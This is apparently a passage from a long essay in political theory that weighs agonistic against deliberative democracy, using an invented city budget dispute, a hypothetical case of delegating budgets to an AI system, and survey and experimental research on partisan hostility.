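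Erman complained in 2009 that Mouffe never says where agonism stops and antagonism begins. Menga (2017), in *Conflicts on the Threshold of Democratic Orders*, found that Mouffe makes agonistic conflict sound close to antagonism when she criticizes other theorists for taking conflict too lightly, but much milder when she sets out her own view. Menga traces Mouffe's difficulties to Carl Schmitt, the German jurist and later Nazi official who defined politics by the distinction between friend and enemy. Mouffe adopted the distinction and tried to soften it. Menga thinks she would have done better to start from Hannah Arendt, who associated politics with people acting together in public.

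August checked every use of the word "conflict" in Mouffe's main theoretical books and found similar inconsistency. In one book she dismisses "mere negotiations" for lacking any antagonistic element, and in another she describes liberal-democratic politics as constant negotiation. She accuses even Arendt, Connolly and Bonnie Honig, who all value conflict, of failing to acknowledge real conflict. August concludes that she applies the label "agonistic" arbitrarily and can therefore use it against any theory she opposes.

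A blurred boundary would do little harm if the clear cases were still easy to judge. The more serious charge is that Mouffe's test gives the wrong result, or none, in cases that look clear. Aytac's *On the limits of the political* gives the example of campaigners who insist that a common vaccine causes autism. They don't reject liberty or equality, so on Mouffe's terms they seem to qualify as adversaries with a claim to be heard. Adding respect for science to the list of shared values wouldn't exclude them, because they say they respect science and that the real scientists have been ignored. Aytac also mentions right-wing populists who profess the shared values, attacking Muslims in the name of women's equality and tolerance.

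### A criterion or the winner's decision

Mouffe denies that reason can draw the neutral line her critics want. She holds that any pluralism must have limits, and she sets hers at the conflictual consensus. In *On the Political* (2005), she argues that democrats should exclude certain demands because they threaten democratic institutions, and that they needn't declare those demands evil or irrational to do so. Any such limit is a political decision, which others should be able to contest.

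Admitting that the line is political is more honest than claiming that it follows from reason, but it doesn't justify drawing the line in any particular place. As Aytac points out, we can't work out what to exclude from the fact that every order must exclude something. A council that excludes tenants has drawn a political line, and so has one that excludes people who would disenfranchise tenants.

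One test of whether Mouffe has a criterion is whether the losers could use it to show that the winners had drawn the line in the wrong place. Sometimes they could. If the council struck tenants off the electoral roll for opposing the new roads, the tenants could object in Mouffe's own terms, because no plausible reading of equality for all would allow it. But the criterion doesn't settle cases where both sides can claim equality with some plausibility. The homeowners' group might argue that people who leave the city within a year shouldn't have an equal say over debts that others will repay. The two sides would disagree about whether that is a reading of equality or an attack on it, and in practice the side with more votes would decide.

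Mouffe says that people should be able to contest the line, but this doesn't quite solve the problem because it is unclear who may contest it. If people whom the council has just declared enemies may contest their exclusion, the council still treats them as adversaries in the most important dispute. If they may not, the winners' decision is final. Mouffe could let enemies speak and use the courts but never enact their programme. That rule would be workable, but she would need to explain why even enemies are owed a voice.

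Simon Critchley put the same difficulty to Laclau in *Is There a Normative Deficit in the Theory of Hegemony?* (2004). Democrats establish hegemonies, and so do authoritarians and party managers. Critchley argued that if Laclau's theory only describes how they do this, it gives no reason to prefer a democratic hegemony to any other, and that if Laclau does prefer one, he relies on an ethical commitment he hadn't stated. Critchley wanted to supply that commitment from the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom ethics begins in an unlimited responsibility to another person. Laclau replied that his theory had never been purely descriptive, because people always describe a society from within one and bring its norms to the description. That may be true, but people bring very different norms, and Laclau's reply gives them no way to decide which to keep.

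Aytac tries to find a criterion without giving up agonism altogether. He borrows the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between what people think they mean by a word and how the word functions in their shared practices. The vaccine campaigners use "science" for whatever they find convincing, but in schools, hospitals and courts the word refers to work that specialists have checked by established methods. So the campaigners are misusing a concept, and others can show this without appealing to a standard outside all social practice. Aytac admits that this argument requires him to give up Mouffe's view that society is political at every level.

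Defining a word by how it is used in practice works well for "science" but less well for political words, because the practice may itself be unjust. When suffragists said that government by the people required votes for women, most countries' election laws excluded women from "the people."

### What deliberative criteria leave out

Agonists can answer that their critics also exclude people and are less open about it. Andrew Schaap makes a version of this argument about societies in which two communities have irreconcilable interests and values. *Beyond the Dichotomy of Agonism and Deliberation* (Yamamoto, 2016) reports that Schaap thinks deliberation in such societies presupposes a moral consensus about what counts as reasonable, which the communities lack. An agonist can listen to people who seem unreasonable and accept that the standard of reasonableness may be at fault.

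This objection has some force even against generous versions of deliberation. Seyla Benhabib, a follower of Habermas, gives everyone an equal chance to speak and to question the discussion's topics and rules. But people who have been left out must show, with good reason, that the proposed norm affects them. Somebody has to judge whether they have shown this, and it will most likely be the people already in the discussion.

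So deliberative theorists face the problem too, but they are better placed to deal with it, because an excluded group can argue that the others have broken Benhabib's conditions and doesn't have to rely only on its own strength.

Some recent defenders of Habermas also question whether he demands the consensus that agonists attack. White (2022), in *Agonism, Democracy, and the Moral Equality of Voice*, argues that readers are wrong to centre his work on the ideal speech situation, an imagined discussion free of coercion and aimed at rational agreement. White centres it instead on a person who interrupts the normal flow of social life by saying "no" to a rule that others take for granted. On this reading, the ideal speech situation is only a collection of intuitions about fair persuasion, useful for spotting where existing institutions fail. Habermas similarly holds in *A New Structural Transformation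 of the Public Sphere* (2023) that people's concern for getting things right fuels their disputes and makes them agonistic.

Mouffe had good reason to read Habermas's theory as one of consensus, since he wrote in the 1980s that reaching understanding is the inherent aim of speech. According to White, Habermas later gave up this strong claim about language, which left his theory without a built-in tendency towards agreement. On this reading, Mouffe's criticism applies to the earlier Habermas, and agonists and deliberative democrats now disagree mainly about whether someone who says "no" is owed an answer.

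### The moral equality of voice

White thinks so, and he bases his alternative on it. He uses "the moral equality of voice" to mean that each person has standing to challenge the norms that govern her life and to demand a justification from those who see no problem with them. They owe her an answer because they live under the same norms, and those who benefit most from a norm have the greatest duty to justify it.

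White arrives at his position by looking for what other agonists lack. Schmitt compared the European states of earlier centuries to men of honour fighting a duel, whose code restrained the violence. White replies that anyone who really believed politics was about subduing enemies would fire just before the signal. Mouffe relies on liberal institutions to hold such people back, but they may end up running those institutions. White cites the attempts to overturn the 2020 American presidential election as a warning.

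White prefers Connolly and Honig, who tie politics less closely to enmity, but he finds their idea of equality underdeveloped. Connolly asks people to respect a world in constant change, and White objects that a society of warriors who honoured one another and lived by combat could meet that requirement. Honig praises oppressed groups that take rights nobody has granted them. In 2020 armed supporters of Donald Trump tried to "take" the streets of some American cities from people protesting against racism, and White doubts that Honig can distinguish the two kinds of taking without bringing in an idea of justice from elsewhere. He argues that his own principle can, because activists who pulled down a Confederate statue had asked for a fair hearing for decades without getting one, while the armed groups were only calling on friends to subdue enemies.

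Mary Scudder and White developed the idea in *The Two Faces of Democracy* (2023). The two faces are deliberation and agonism, and they want citizens to decide in each situation which one better serves the equality of voice. Citizens should argue with opponents who are willing to listen and build something together with them, but may have to fight people who have no democratic disposition.

Tampio, a political theorist who trained as an agonist, admired the book in a 2024 review but noted that its model democrats come from the left and its threats mainly from the populist right. He found no primary sources from the right in it, and asked whether the authors could respect any right-wing disruption. His objection applies to the principle as well as the examples, because many of the armed men in 2020 would also have said that nobody had listened to them for decades. White can't rule against them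 if he judges by how aggrieved people feel. To judge whether they really lacked a hearing, he needs evidence about who spoke, who answered and what changed, and a judge whom both sides have some reason to trust.

That leaves White's principle open to abuse, but it is still a criterion, which Mouffe's line often isn't. A conservative farmer can use it against a progressive council if he can show that a rule governs him, that he has challenged it, and that nobody who benefits from it has given him a proper answer. The council may deny this, but the two sides are then arguing about facts that don't depend on who won the election.

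### Three hard cases

Suppose a party wins seats on the city council by promising to abolish elections permanently, on the grounds that they set neighbours against one another. Defenders of all the theories would reject its programme. Mouffe would call the party an enemy, since it attacks the institutions through which adversaries compete. A deliberative democrat would let its members speak but would deny that their programme could ever be legitimate, because it would leave no one able to reopen the question. White would add that it silences people who haven't yet had occasion to object.

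Knops, following Habermas, defends deliberation by arguing that nobody can challenge the freedom to question without using it. This works against a speaker who denies that freedom to everyone, but not against the party's leader, who can use his own freedom to argue against other people's. His position is unfair but not self-contradictory. Condemning it requires the premise that others have the same standing as he does, which White at least states openly.

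Calling the party an enemy also leaves open what to do about it. Germany's Constitutional Court can ban parties that seek to abolish the democratic order. In 2017 it found the far-right NPD hostile to the constitution but declined to ban it because the party was too weak to succeed. A court applying Mouffe's distinction would still have to decide how dangerous an enemy must be before banning it.

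A second party accepts elections and campaigns to hand every decision to the AI. Its members sincerely argue that councillors have always listened to the loudest residents and that the system will give each resident equal weight. On Mouffe's criterion they look like adversaries, because they profess liberty and equality, interpret them in an unusual way, and want to replace the existing order with another. If they win and the law they propose is easy to repeal, an agonist should accept the defeat and start campaigning for the next election. If the law forbids repeal, the party is abolishing elections by other means, and the first case applies.

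In the likelier arrangement, which lies between these, the council could repeal the law, but few people take opposition to the system seriously. Mouffe's distinction between adversaries and enemies doesn't exclude this kind of AI rule, because nobody has rejected liberty, equality or the vote. She can still call it depoliticization, but she needs more than the distinction to show that its supporters have wronged anyone.

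Deliberative democrats have stronger grounds for objecting to AI rule than agonists do. Habermas requires the people affected by a norm to actually argue about it. He doesn't accept a thinker's estimate of what they would have agreed to, so he shouldn't accept a machine's either. One vote to delegate decisions to a machine can't settle the matter for residents who arrive or grow up later, because they can demand reasons too.

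On White's view, those reasons have to come from the people who benefit from the welfare measure. The AI system neither loses when the youth club closes nor gains from a smoother road. Even if it can explain the measure to a tenant better than any councillor could, the people who benefit still owe the tenant an answer. White's view still allows AI to draw up budgets. An elected official who had to defend the measure in public, and could lose office over it, might satisfy White, since homeowners don't answer tenants in person now either.

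The third case concerns people whose demand the system can't register. Suppose the improved hill road would cross an unmarked burial ground, and descendants of the dead object. The system reads their letters and can summarize them accurately, as current language models would. But it can enter the objection into the budget only as an effect on welfare, so it records that forty residents feel strongly about a little-used piece of land. The descendants say that the city owes something to the dead, regardless of how the living feel, and that no gain in driving time could make up for failing to honor that obligation.

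The descendants count as adversaries under Mouffe's criterion, since nothing they want threatens liberty or equality, but that status does little to help them. Her account of hegemony is more useful because it explains how a measure can look neutral and still exclude them, and Schaap's willingness to hear claims that sound unreasonable also helps. A mediator who shared Dryzek's fear of hardened identities might turn the dispute towards practical needs, such as access to the site and a memorial. The descendants might welcome that, or they might say that the mediator had been more polite than the system but had made the same mistake.

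Deliberation doesn't automatically do better. *Democratic Equality Beyond Deliberation* argues that it can't fulfill its egalitarian promise without background conditions of hermeneutic justice, which roughly means that people need a fair chance to make their experience intelligible to others. An equal chance to speak is worth less to someone whose listeners have already miscategorized what she says. White's principle has the same weakness, though it identifies the right target. The descendants are challenging the welfare measure itself, so recalculating their score, however carefully, wouldn't answer them.

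### Objecting without a criterion

Some agonists might prefer to use no criterion and simply keep exposing exclusions. They could still say a fair amount against AI rule. If the council called the budget neutral, they could use premise 2 to refute that claim by its own standard, because the descendants' case alone would show that the system hadn't counted everything residents care about.

But a defender of AI rule can concede all of this. She can say that the measure is a choice, but that most residents like it and the old council excluded people too. An agonist without a criterion has no reply, because he has shown only that the system exercises power, as every arrangement does. In *Agonistic Critiques of Liberalism*, Fossen (2008) argues more generally that agonists who start from pluralism need further normative commitments.

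Premise 3 is such a commitment, and it needs a reason why losers are owed a continuing contest. The moral equality of voice would be one. Mouffe is unlikely to accept it as a truth that reason obliges everyone to recognize, but her theory allows her to adopt it as her own reading of equality and defend it against rival readings. The tenants could then hold her to that reading if a council she supported stopped answering them.

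## Whether agonism romanticizes conflict

Even a perfect test for telling adversaries from enemies would describe people only at the time of the test. The tenants and homeowners might at first accept each other's right to compete, then deny it six months later. If open contest caused the change, agonists are recommending something that produces the enmity they fear.

Critics who say that agonists romanticize conflict often mean that agonists ignore how it escalates. They can also mean that agonists overrate what conflict does for democracy, or that they forget whom it harms. These objections need separate answers, because a conflict could bring large benefits and never escalate, and the harm could still fall on people who were too weak to fight.

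### What conflict is good for

Mouffe expects open conflict to make democracies better and more stable. Deveaux (1999) complains in *Agonism and pluralism* that agonists often don't explain why conflict should be a sign of a healthy democracy.

Agonists can draw on earlier sociologists to explain how conflict can be useful. Simmel argued in *The Sociology of Conflict* (1904) that hatred, envy and want drive people apart, but that fighting is itself a way of associating with others. The American sociologist Lewis Coser developed the idea in the 1950s. He argued that conflict makes opponents who had no previous relationship find out what the other side wants, and that over time they often settle on rules for fighting. He also thought that conflict pushes societies to try new arrangements.

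Simmel gave lawsuits and economic competition as examples of conflict that rules have made calmer and less personal. If the tenants sue the city over the youth club, they have to put their grievance in terms a judge can rule on and listen to the city's answer. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann added that trials and elections rarely produce real agreement. Participants play their parts, adjust their expectations and mostly accept the outcome, even if they still think it was wrong.

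August and Westphal (2024), in *Theorizing democratic conflicts beyond agonism*, draw on this tradition to list ways conflict can help a democracy: it can bring neglected groups into public life, reveal problems early and bring out possible solutions. The belief that conflict is productive therefore rests on more than agonists' enthusiasm.

But some of the stability comes from exhaustion. A lawsuit uses up the parties' money and energy, and after enough rounds they want to stop and the public has lost interest. By the time the tenants win, the teenagers who used the club may be too old for it. The city has stayed calm, but the tenants have gained very little. August and Westphal point out that conflict that integrates people in this way preserves the existing arrangement and emancipates no one. Mouffe wants conflict to stabilize democracy and also to open it to change, but here it brings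 stability at the expense of change.

Laclau valued conflict partly because he thought it kept beliefs and institutions open to revision. In *Radical democracy, populism, and ideological entrenchment*, Góis Moreira argues that conflict tends to make both more rigid. People who fight opponents without studying their ideas stop seeing their own from the outside, and become less able to change them. He wants Marxists and conservatives to read each other. Laclau has a partial answer, since a society can change course when a new majority wins, even if nobody on the losing side has changed their mind. But new majorities usually need some people to change sides, and entrenchment makes that less likely.

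### How adversaries become enemies

Mouffe never sets out a theory of conflict, so August reconstructed one by searching her books for the word. On his reading, she assumes that conflict is permanent, stirs emotions and builds collective identities. His search can't prove that she overlooked something, because it can miss passages that discuss conflict in other terms. Her defenders could answer him by pointing to a passage that fills the gap he describes.

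August argues in *Understanding democratic conflicts* that the emotion and shared identity that unite a group also harden it against its rivals and its own dissenters. Mouffe wants political movements to build passionate collective identities, and she warns against enmity, but she doesn't explain how movements can build these identities without creating enmity. August and Westphal add that she asks how enemies can become adversaries but neglects the reverse.

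They describe escalation as a loop, relying especially on the American sociologist Randall Collins and his *C-Escalation and D-Escalation* (2012):

1. Conflict with outsiders draws the members of a group closer together.
2. The members commit themselves more strongly to the cause and drive out people who are neutral or have doubts.
3. Those who remain believe worse things about their rivals and turn to harsher tactics.
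4. The rivals feel threatened and go through the same steps, which gives the first group new reasons to close ranks.

Both sides also look for allies, whose money and numbers let them fight harder and longer.

Each step can look reasonable at the time, as in this invented case. Suppose the city still has its old council and no AI system. In April the council proposes closing the youth club to pay for the hill roads. Forty tenants form a committee to save the club, and a homeowners' association supports the roads. Everyone expects a vote and expects the losers to try again next year. A tenant and a homeowner who coach the same football team argue about it cheerfully after training.

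The committee needs a crowd for the June meeting, so it prints shirts and reminds people that riverside families built the club themselves. One member suggests opening the club three nights a week instead of five. The others ask whose side she is on, and she stops coming. The committee is now more hardline, although no remaining member has changed their mind. To save time, the members let the chairman choose tactics without a vote.

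In July the chairman has people block the hill road during the morning rush. A false rumour goes round the hill that a protester spat at a child, and homeowners who would have asked for a witness in April now repeat it. The association's own moderates fall silent, and the football team loses a coach. The association asks shopkeepers to display its posters and the committee boycotts the shops that do, so shopkeepers who only wanted lower taxes have to pick a side.

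By October the two groups are also fighting about parking, policing and school places. The association asks the council to remove short-term renters from the electoral roll, and the committee wants the council to stop hearing from the association. Both still say they believe in equality, but each denies the other's right to compete, so by Mouffe's definition they are enemies.

August and Westphal distinguish conflicts that intensify from conflicts that spread. The conflict here does both, because the demands and hostility grow while more people and topics get drawn in, but it could have done only one. A dispute can also drag on for years at low intensity. August and Westphal think this does its own damage, because people come to believe that their institutions can't solve anything.

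The committee's decision to let its chairman choose the tactics is also typical. Simmel observed that a struggle changes each side's internal structure. As *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel* summarizes the point, a group can allow a good deal of local autonomy in peacetime but has to centralize once a fight breaks out. A movement for radical democracy may therefore become less democratic inside as it fights. August finds it surprising that Mouffe says so little about this, because her theory took shape among critics of Marxism in the 1970s and 1980s who often attacked Marxist parties for dominating their members. This process isn't inevitable. *Solidarity in Conflict* argues that solidarity is most democratic when it is open to conflict, and the committee could have kept the member who proposed three nights. It would then have gone into the June meeting less united, which is why groups in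 a fight are tempted not to keep such members.

### Why most disputes stop

Collins remarks that in a computer simulation of his loop, conflict would escalate to infinity, but real disputes seldom do. McClelland (2014), in *Cycles of Conflict*, objects that Collins relies heavily on feedback but never specifies it mathematically. This matters because the same loop can die away or escalate, depending on how severe each reply is. If every hostile act provokes a reply 0.8 times as severe, the replies shrink and the whole exchange adds up to only five times the first act. If each reply is 1.2 times as severe, the tenth is about six times as bad as the act that started it. So we can't tell which will happen in the city just from knowing that a loop exists.

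August and Westphal list several things that weaken the replies. People get bored and tired, money runs out, and jobs and parents' evenings compete for their attention. A group can also feel close without turning on anyone. They cite the Planet Protection Society, an American grassroots group whose members had strong solidarity but cared so much about having fun that they avoided external conflict. Cross-cutting ties also help, because two people who oppose each other over the club may be allies over the school or have to run a football team together. These ties are less reliable once a conflict has escalated sharply, and people sometimes fight more bitterly with a friend they think has betrayed them.

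August himself holds that the dangers of conflict don't refute the claim that it can be productive, but he objects that agonists haven't worked out when it is. In the invented case, the harm came after the June meeting. If the city had banned the committee in April to prevent that harm, it would also have lost the early warning.

### Who pays for the fight

Lois McNay, a political theorist at Oxford, is the main source of the charge that agonists overlook people who can't fight. In *The Misguided Search for the Political* (2014), she accuses Mouffe, Rancière, Connolly, Tully and others of "social weightlessness", a term she takes from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. She argues that they treat the political as a realm of freedom and open possibility, separate from ordinary social life, and pay too little attention to how social life affects people.

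McNay told Max Muir in an interview that political theorists tend to assume people are already political agents who will take part once someone has clarified the rules. She is more interested in why people in intolerable circumstances so often do nothing. Part of her answer is that people internalize inequality and come to limit themselves, and that misery makes them hopeless, so they stop seeing alternatives.

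A cleaner who lives by the river, for example, might work nights and have two teenagers at the youth club. The housing office has ignored her letters about damp for six years, and she no longer expects anything she says to matter. The committee fights partly on her behalf, but she has never been to a meeting. If the club closes, she loses more than the chairman does, and if the fight turns hostile, she still has to walk past the boycotted shop every day. Under premise 3, losers must be able to keep contesting a settlement, but she is unlikely to use that right.

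McNay's critics call this view miserabilism and say that it denies oppressed people's capacity to resist. She replies that it is important to affirm that capacity but also necessary to remember the most powerless. *Post-foundational Ontology and the Charge of Social Weightlessness in Radical Democratic Theory* (2017) defends radical democracy. It accepts much of her case against the theorists she names, but denies that the fault lies in theorizing about the political as such. It prefers the work of Oliver Marchart, who treats the political and the social as shaping each other. As a defence of agonism, the article concedes nearly everything McNay wanted, because it admits that Marchart too says little about what stops people from acting and recommends her approach to address this.

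But her argument also applies to deliberation, which favours people with free evenings and confidence in speaking. The cleaner needs much less time and confidence to vote, and agonists and their critics both tend to overlook this reason to value voting.

Deveaux applies a similar worry to cultural minorities. Agonists often say that agonistic democracy would include minorities better than liberalism does, a claim she calls "simply unfounded". Connolly and Bonnie Honig rely on Hannah Arendt's praise of plurality, but Deveaux argues that Arendt meant the uniqueness of individuals and distrusted politics based on race, culture or nation. Some religious and ethnic communities also prefer to stay out of politics, and a theory whose ideal is the active citizen has little to offer them. Like Dryzek, she doubts that public conflict loosens group identities, because people who are always arguing find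 it harder to notice what they share.

Deveaux can fairly call the claim unfounded, since it lacks evidence, but that doesn't show it is false, and she offers no evidence for the opposite. August and Westphal mention a case that favours the agonists, in which civil disobedience put racial inequality on the American political agenda. The civil rights movement could hardly have waited to be invited into the debate. Deveaux's alternative is mediation, in which a third party gets hostile groups to listen and extracts concessions without asking them to agree on values. She quotes Dryzek's warning that mediation can be a veneer of participation that lets the powerful co-opt the weak. Deliberative democrats can't claim a clear advantage here, since Deveaux (2017) notes in *Deliberative Democracy and Multiculturalism* that they too face criticism for including minorities on unjust terms.

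### Three replies

Connolly answers the charge of romanticism with agonistic respect. He asks opponents to show forbearance and to start from a presumption of generosity. He thinks people can learn this by examining how accident and upbringing formed their own convictions, and that the habit will spread as more of them enjoy its benefits. In April it might have spared the city a lot of trouble, because the member who proposed three nights would have got a hearing. After the road blockade, an appeal to generosity would probably have sounded like surrender. August and Westphal similarly think that respect works best at low to moderate levels of escalation, and that self-criticism becomes useful again afterwards, when winners show restraint and people begin to retell what happened.

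So Connolly answers part of the charge about escalation. He deals less well with the burden of forbearance, which is heavier for one side than the other. If everybody is generous and nothing changes, the homeowners get their road and the tenants lose their club. McNay makes this objection to Connolly's ethos, which she thinks favours the status quo.

Tully's more demanding principle, *audi alteram partem* ("hear the other side"), obliges people to explain themselves and to assume that they always have something to learn from their opponents. He developed it with Canada's Indigenous peoples in mind, contrasting a treaty relationship, in which the parties talk as equals, with a colonial one, in which one side treats the other as wards. He doesn't expect the talking to end in consensus.

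This duty directly answers Góis Moreira's complaint about entrenchment, and it may work even after violence. August and Westphal describe an abortion dispute in a Boston suburb that escalated to a lethal attack on a clinic. Years later, leaders from both sides disclosed that they had been holding talks, in which they had come to see the trade-offs in their own positions and grown close to their opponents. But they held these talks away from the public contest, which suggests that Tully's remedy sometimes depends on a pause in the kind of politics agonists recommend. Tully also doesn't say what people should do when the other side won't listen. The civil rights movement needed disobedience to get a hearing at all, and disobedience can start the loop.

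Mouffe would say that the critics have misread her. She has never praised enmity, and the purpose of agonism is to tame it. That answers the crudest accusation, that she likes conflict for its own sake, and Westphal, in *Polarization, Agonism and the Crisis of Democracy*, argues that agonistic theory can explain why polarization harms democracies. But agonism's purpose doesn't answer August's objection, which is about means, because anyone who wants to tame enmity still needs to know what increases it.

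Some of what Mouffe prescribes may increase hostility between political sides. She wants clearly different parties of left and right, and she wants movements to join many separate struggles into one "us" with a shared emotional identity. Cross-cutting ties limit hostility because people who are opponents on one issue are often allies on another. The more successfully a movement persuades tenants, cyclists and young parents that they all have the same opponent, the fewer of those ties survive. Mouffe could reply that weak political identities leave people open to nationalists' appeals, and the European voting studies give that fear modest support. Both dangers may be real. If so, a democracy needs enough shared identity to give people a side and enough crossed loyalties to stop them hating the other side, and Mouffe's theory doesn't specify how much of each it needs.

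Mouffe's best reply is that every victory is provisional. August and Westphal observe that democracies restrain escalation by promising that people can escalate again later. The tenants can go home after losing the vote because there will be another one next autumn. Mouffe can therefore argue that the contest itself provides some of the restraint.

In their replies, agonists show that they know conflict is dangerous, but they mostly concede that contest needs support from habits and institutions that agonism doesn't explain. The replies do very little for the cleaner. Premise 3 stands because it rests on what losers are owed, but the harms and burdens of conflict still matter to it, since they can be too great to justify giving people what they are owed.

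### Whether the costs favour AI rule

A defender of AI rule could use August's loop and McNay's cleaner to argue for the budget system. The arguments would succeed only if the system avoided those harms without causing worse ones.

AI rule might avoid some escalation. If no council votes on the budget, nobody has to fill a hall in June or print shirts. The tenants may also find it harder to hate homeowners who never voted to close their club. But groups can organize around surveys too. If the replies affect the welfare score, the committee has a reason to tell tenants how to answer, and to distrust a member who admits she would like better roads. A fight over the welfare measure, or over repealing the law, could be fiercer than the old annual quarrel because the winners would shape every later budget. The tenants would also lose the promise of another vote next autumn, which had helped them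 accept defeat. Nobody yet knows which effects would be larger.

The system could still give early warning. A current language model could read thousands of letters and might detect trouble by the river sooner than a busy councillor. But the warning helps only if someone has the authority to change course, including when the measure itself is the problem.

The cleaner's case is the better argument for AI rule. The system can count her even if she attends nothing, and it needn't give the chairman extra weight because he shouts. Much of this benefit doesn't require AI rule, since a council that used the same surveys as advice could count her too. But under AI rule the council can't ignore the survey when the association complains, which is a real gain for someone whom officials have ignored for six years. However, she then depends entirely on how the system's designers decided to count her,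 and if they got it wrong, she has even less practice in objecting than before. McNay closely links disempowerment to depoliticization, so she would probably expect AI rule to put more people in the cleaner's position.

The comparison could come out differently in a city where budget meetings end in stabbings. August and Westphal suggest allowing time and bringing in third parties when a conflict has escalated sharply, and handing the budget to the system for two years might do both. That would justify a temporary law, but not keeping the system in charge once the tenants and homeowners could sit in the same room again.

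## What research on partisan hostility shows

The city's slide from April to October is fictional, so it shows how adversaries could become enemies but not how often they do. Political scientists have spent about fifteen years measuring hostility between real political camps, mostly in the United States. Most of them measured dislike, whereas Mouffe's enemies are people who deny each other's right to compete, so both sides of the argument over agonism move too quickly when they apply these findings to it. Critics can say that Americans have two clearly different parties, as Mouffe recommends, and can't stand each other, and agonists can answer that agonism aims to prevent this hostility.

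### What a feeling thermometer records

Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey question on which people rate a party or its supporters from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). In the University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous* (2026), the political scientist Lars Erik Berntzen gives the example of rating his own party 90 and the opposing party 10, which makes his score 90 − 10 = 80.

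Subtracting people's rating of the other party from their rating of their own can give the same score for different attitudes. Someone who is enthusiastic about her own party (95) and has no strong feelings about the other (50) scores 45, as does someone who is lukewarm about his own party (50) and strongly dislikes the other (5). Many researchers therefore look separately at how people rate the other side. Whether the question is about politicians or ordinary voters also matters, and where there are several parties, researchers have to decide which count as "the other side". *Appraising Measurements of Affective Polarisation in Multiparty Systems*, which draws on 2,174 people in Belgium and the Netherlands, reports that the apparent consequences of affective polarization vary strongly with the measure.

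Disagreeing about issues is different from disliking the other side. A tenant who would spend the whole budget on the youth club and a homeowner who would spend it all on roads may still rate each other 80 out of 100 for warmth if they coach football together. Two residents who want nearly the same budget may rate each other 10 because they support rival parties. But disagreement and dislike are connected. *Beyond observational relationships* reports an experiment in ten Western countries in which policy disputes caused affective polarization, so anyone who wants more open disagreement, as agonists do, should expect some dislike to come with it.

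### Evidence that hostility does harm

Partisan hostility affects decisions that have nothing to do with politics. In *Fear and Loathing across Party Lines* (2015), Iyengar and Westwood asked Americans to award a scholarship to one of two school-leavers whose CVs contained hints of their politics. About four in five partisans chose the applicant from their own party, and most still did so when the other applicant had better grades. *Tribalism in America* reports on games that 1,210 Americans played in May 2019, in which they decided how much money to give to strangers, entrust to them or pay into a common pot. Partisan bias in behaviour had grown since the Obama years.

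Mouffe could accept all this and point out that nobody in these studies denied anyone's right to compete. But a riverside teenager who loses a scholarship because of her parents' politics has still been harmed by a political conflict she didn't choose to join. Agonists have to count such harm even when everyone involved would pass Mouffe's test.

*How Affective Polarization Undermines Support for Democratic Norms* (Kingzette et al., 2021) compared American surveys from 2012 and 2019. In 2019, when Donald Trump was president, more hostile Republicans tended to oppose constitutional protections and more hostile Democrats tended to support them. In 2012, under Barack Obama, the pattern was reversed. Hostile partisans seem to value limits on power mainly when the other side holds it. This is awkward for agonists because premise 3 depends on winners respecting the rights of losers, and the more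 hostile winners tended to show weaker support for constitutional protections.

*The relationship between affective polarization and democratic backsliding* (Orhan, 2022) examined 170 elections in 53 countries and found that rising affective polarization went together with backsliding, the gradual weakening of democratic institutions. But this correlation doesn't show which came first. A president who packs the courts gives his opponents good reason to dislike the people who voted for him, so backsliding could cause the hostility. *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America*, a review by James Druckman, Donald Green and Shanto Iyengar, found little evidence of a direct link in the United States.

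### Experiments that lower hostility

If hostility weakens support for democracy, making people less hostile should strengthen it. Several teams have tested this by changing how a randomly chosen group feels about the other party and then asking about democratic norms.

Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability*, ran five experiments with 12,341 Americans. Four of them used a trust game, in which one player gets some money and can send part of it to a second player. The researchers triple the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. Every participant was a second player. Some learned that a supporter of the other party had sent them a large share, apparently because of their party, and others learned that one had sent nothing. After three rounds, the people whom opponents had seemed to trust felt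 much warmer towards the other party. The change was about as large as the growth in American partisan hostility over three decades, but in the opposite direction. They also felt more comfortable dealing with the other party's supporters. But they were no more supportive of democratic norms or cooperation between the parties, and no more willing to punish their own member of Congress for votes they disagreed with.

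Voelkel, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes*, got a similar result from three studies with 8,385 people. Some participants wrote about someone they liked from the other party, and others saw accurate figures on what its supporters believe. In the third study, some people watched a video about the friendship between Joe Biden and the Republican senator John McCain, while a control group watched one about the history of neckties. Dislike of the other party fell by 2 to 4 points out of 100, but support for violence, for undemocratic candidates and for drawing electoral districts to weaken the other party's votes did not change.

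A fall of 2 to 4 points might be too small to affect anything else. In 2024 a much larger team produced bigger changes. For *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and their colleagues collected 252 proposals from academics and campaigners, chose 25, and tested them on 32,059 American partisans. They measured animosity by combining a thermometer rating with a decision about how much of a real 50 cents to share with a supporter of the other party. People who received no treatment gave away 17.6 cents on average.

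Of the 25 treatments, 23 reduced animosity. The average reduction was 5 points, or about eight years' worth of the recent American increase, and the largest was 10.5 points. Only six treatments reduced support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election, and only five reduced support for violence. The most effective treatments also differed from one outcome to another. A treatment's effect on animosity had a correlation of 0.25 with its effect on support for undemocratic practices and −0.02 with its effect on support for violence. Academics and practitioners in the field had forecast correlations of about 0.5 for both. If animosity drove people to abandon democratic norms, the treatments that reduced it most should also have done the most to strengthen support for those norms.

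Those figures are imprecise because each rests on only 25 treatments. If the 25 are treated as a random sample, a rough calculation shows that a correlation of 0.25 is compatible with a true value anywhere between −0.2 and 0.6, a range that includes the experts' forecast. The figure for violence does rule the forecast out. Animosity did seem to matter for one outcome, since treatments that reduced it also tended to make people less willing to vote for undemocratic candidates from their own party, with a correlation of 0.56. The team suggests that people judge an undemocratic act on its merits, but that hostility affects their vote because abandoning a bad candidate would help the other side.

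So hostility may do its damage through elections. A tenant might sincerely think that homeowners should keep the vote and still support a candidate who would take it away, because otherwise the homeowners would win. Before any treatment had affected them, participants' average support for undemocratic practices was 26.5 out of 100, but their average willingness to vote for candidates who engage in them was 52.5. Mouffe's test doesn't measure what people would give up to protect their opponents' right to compete.

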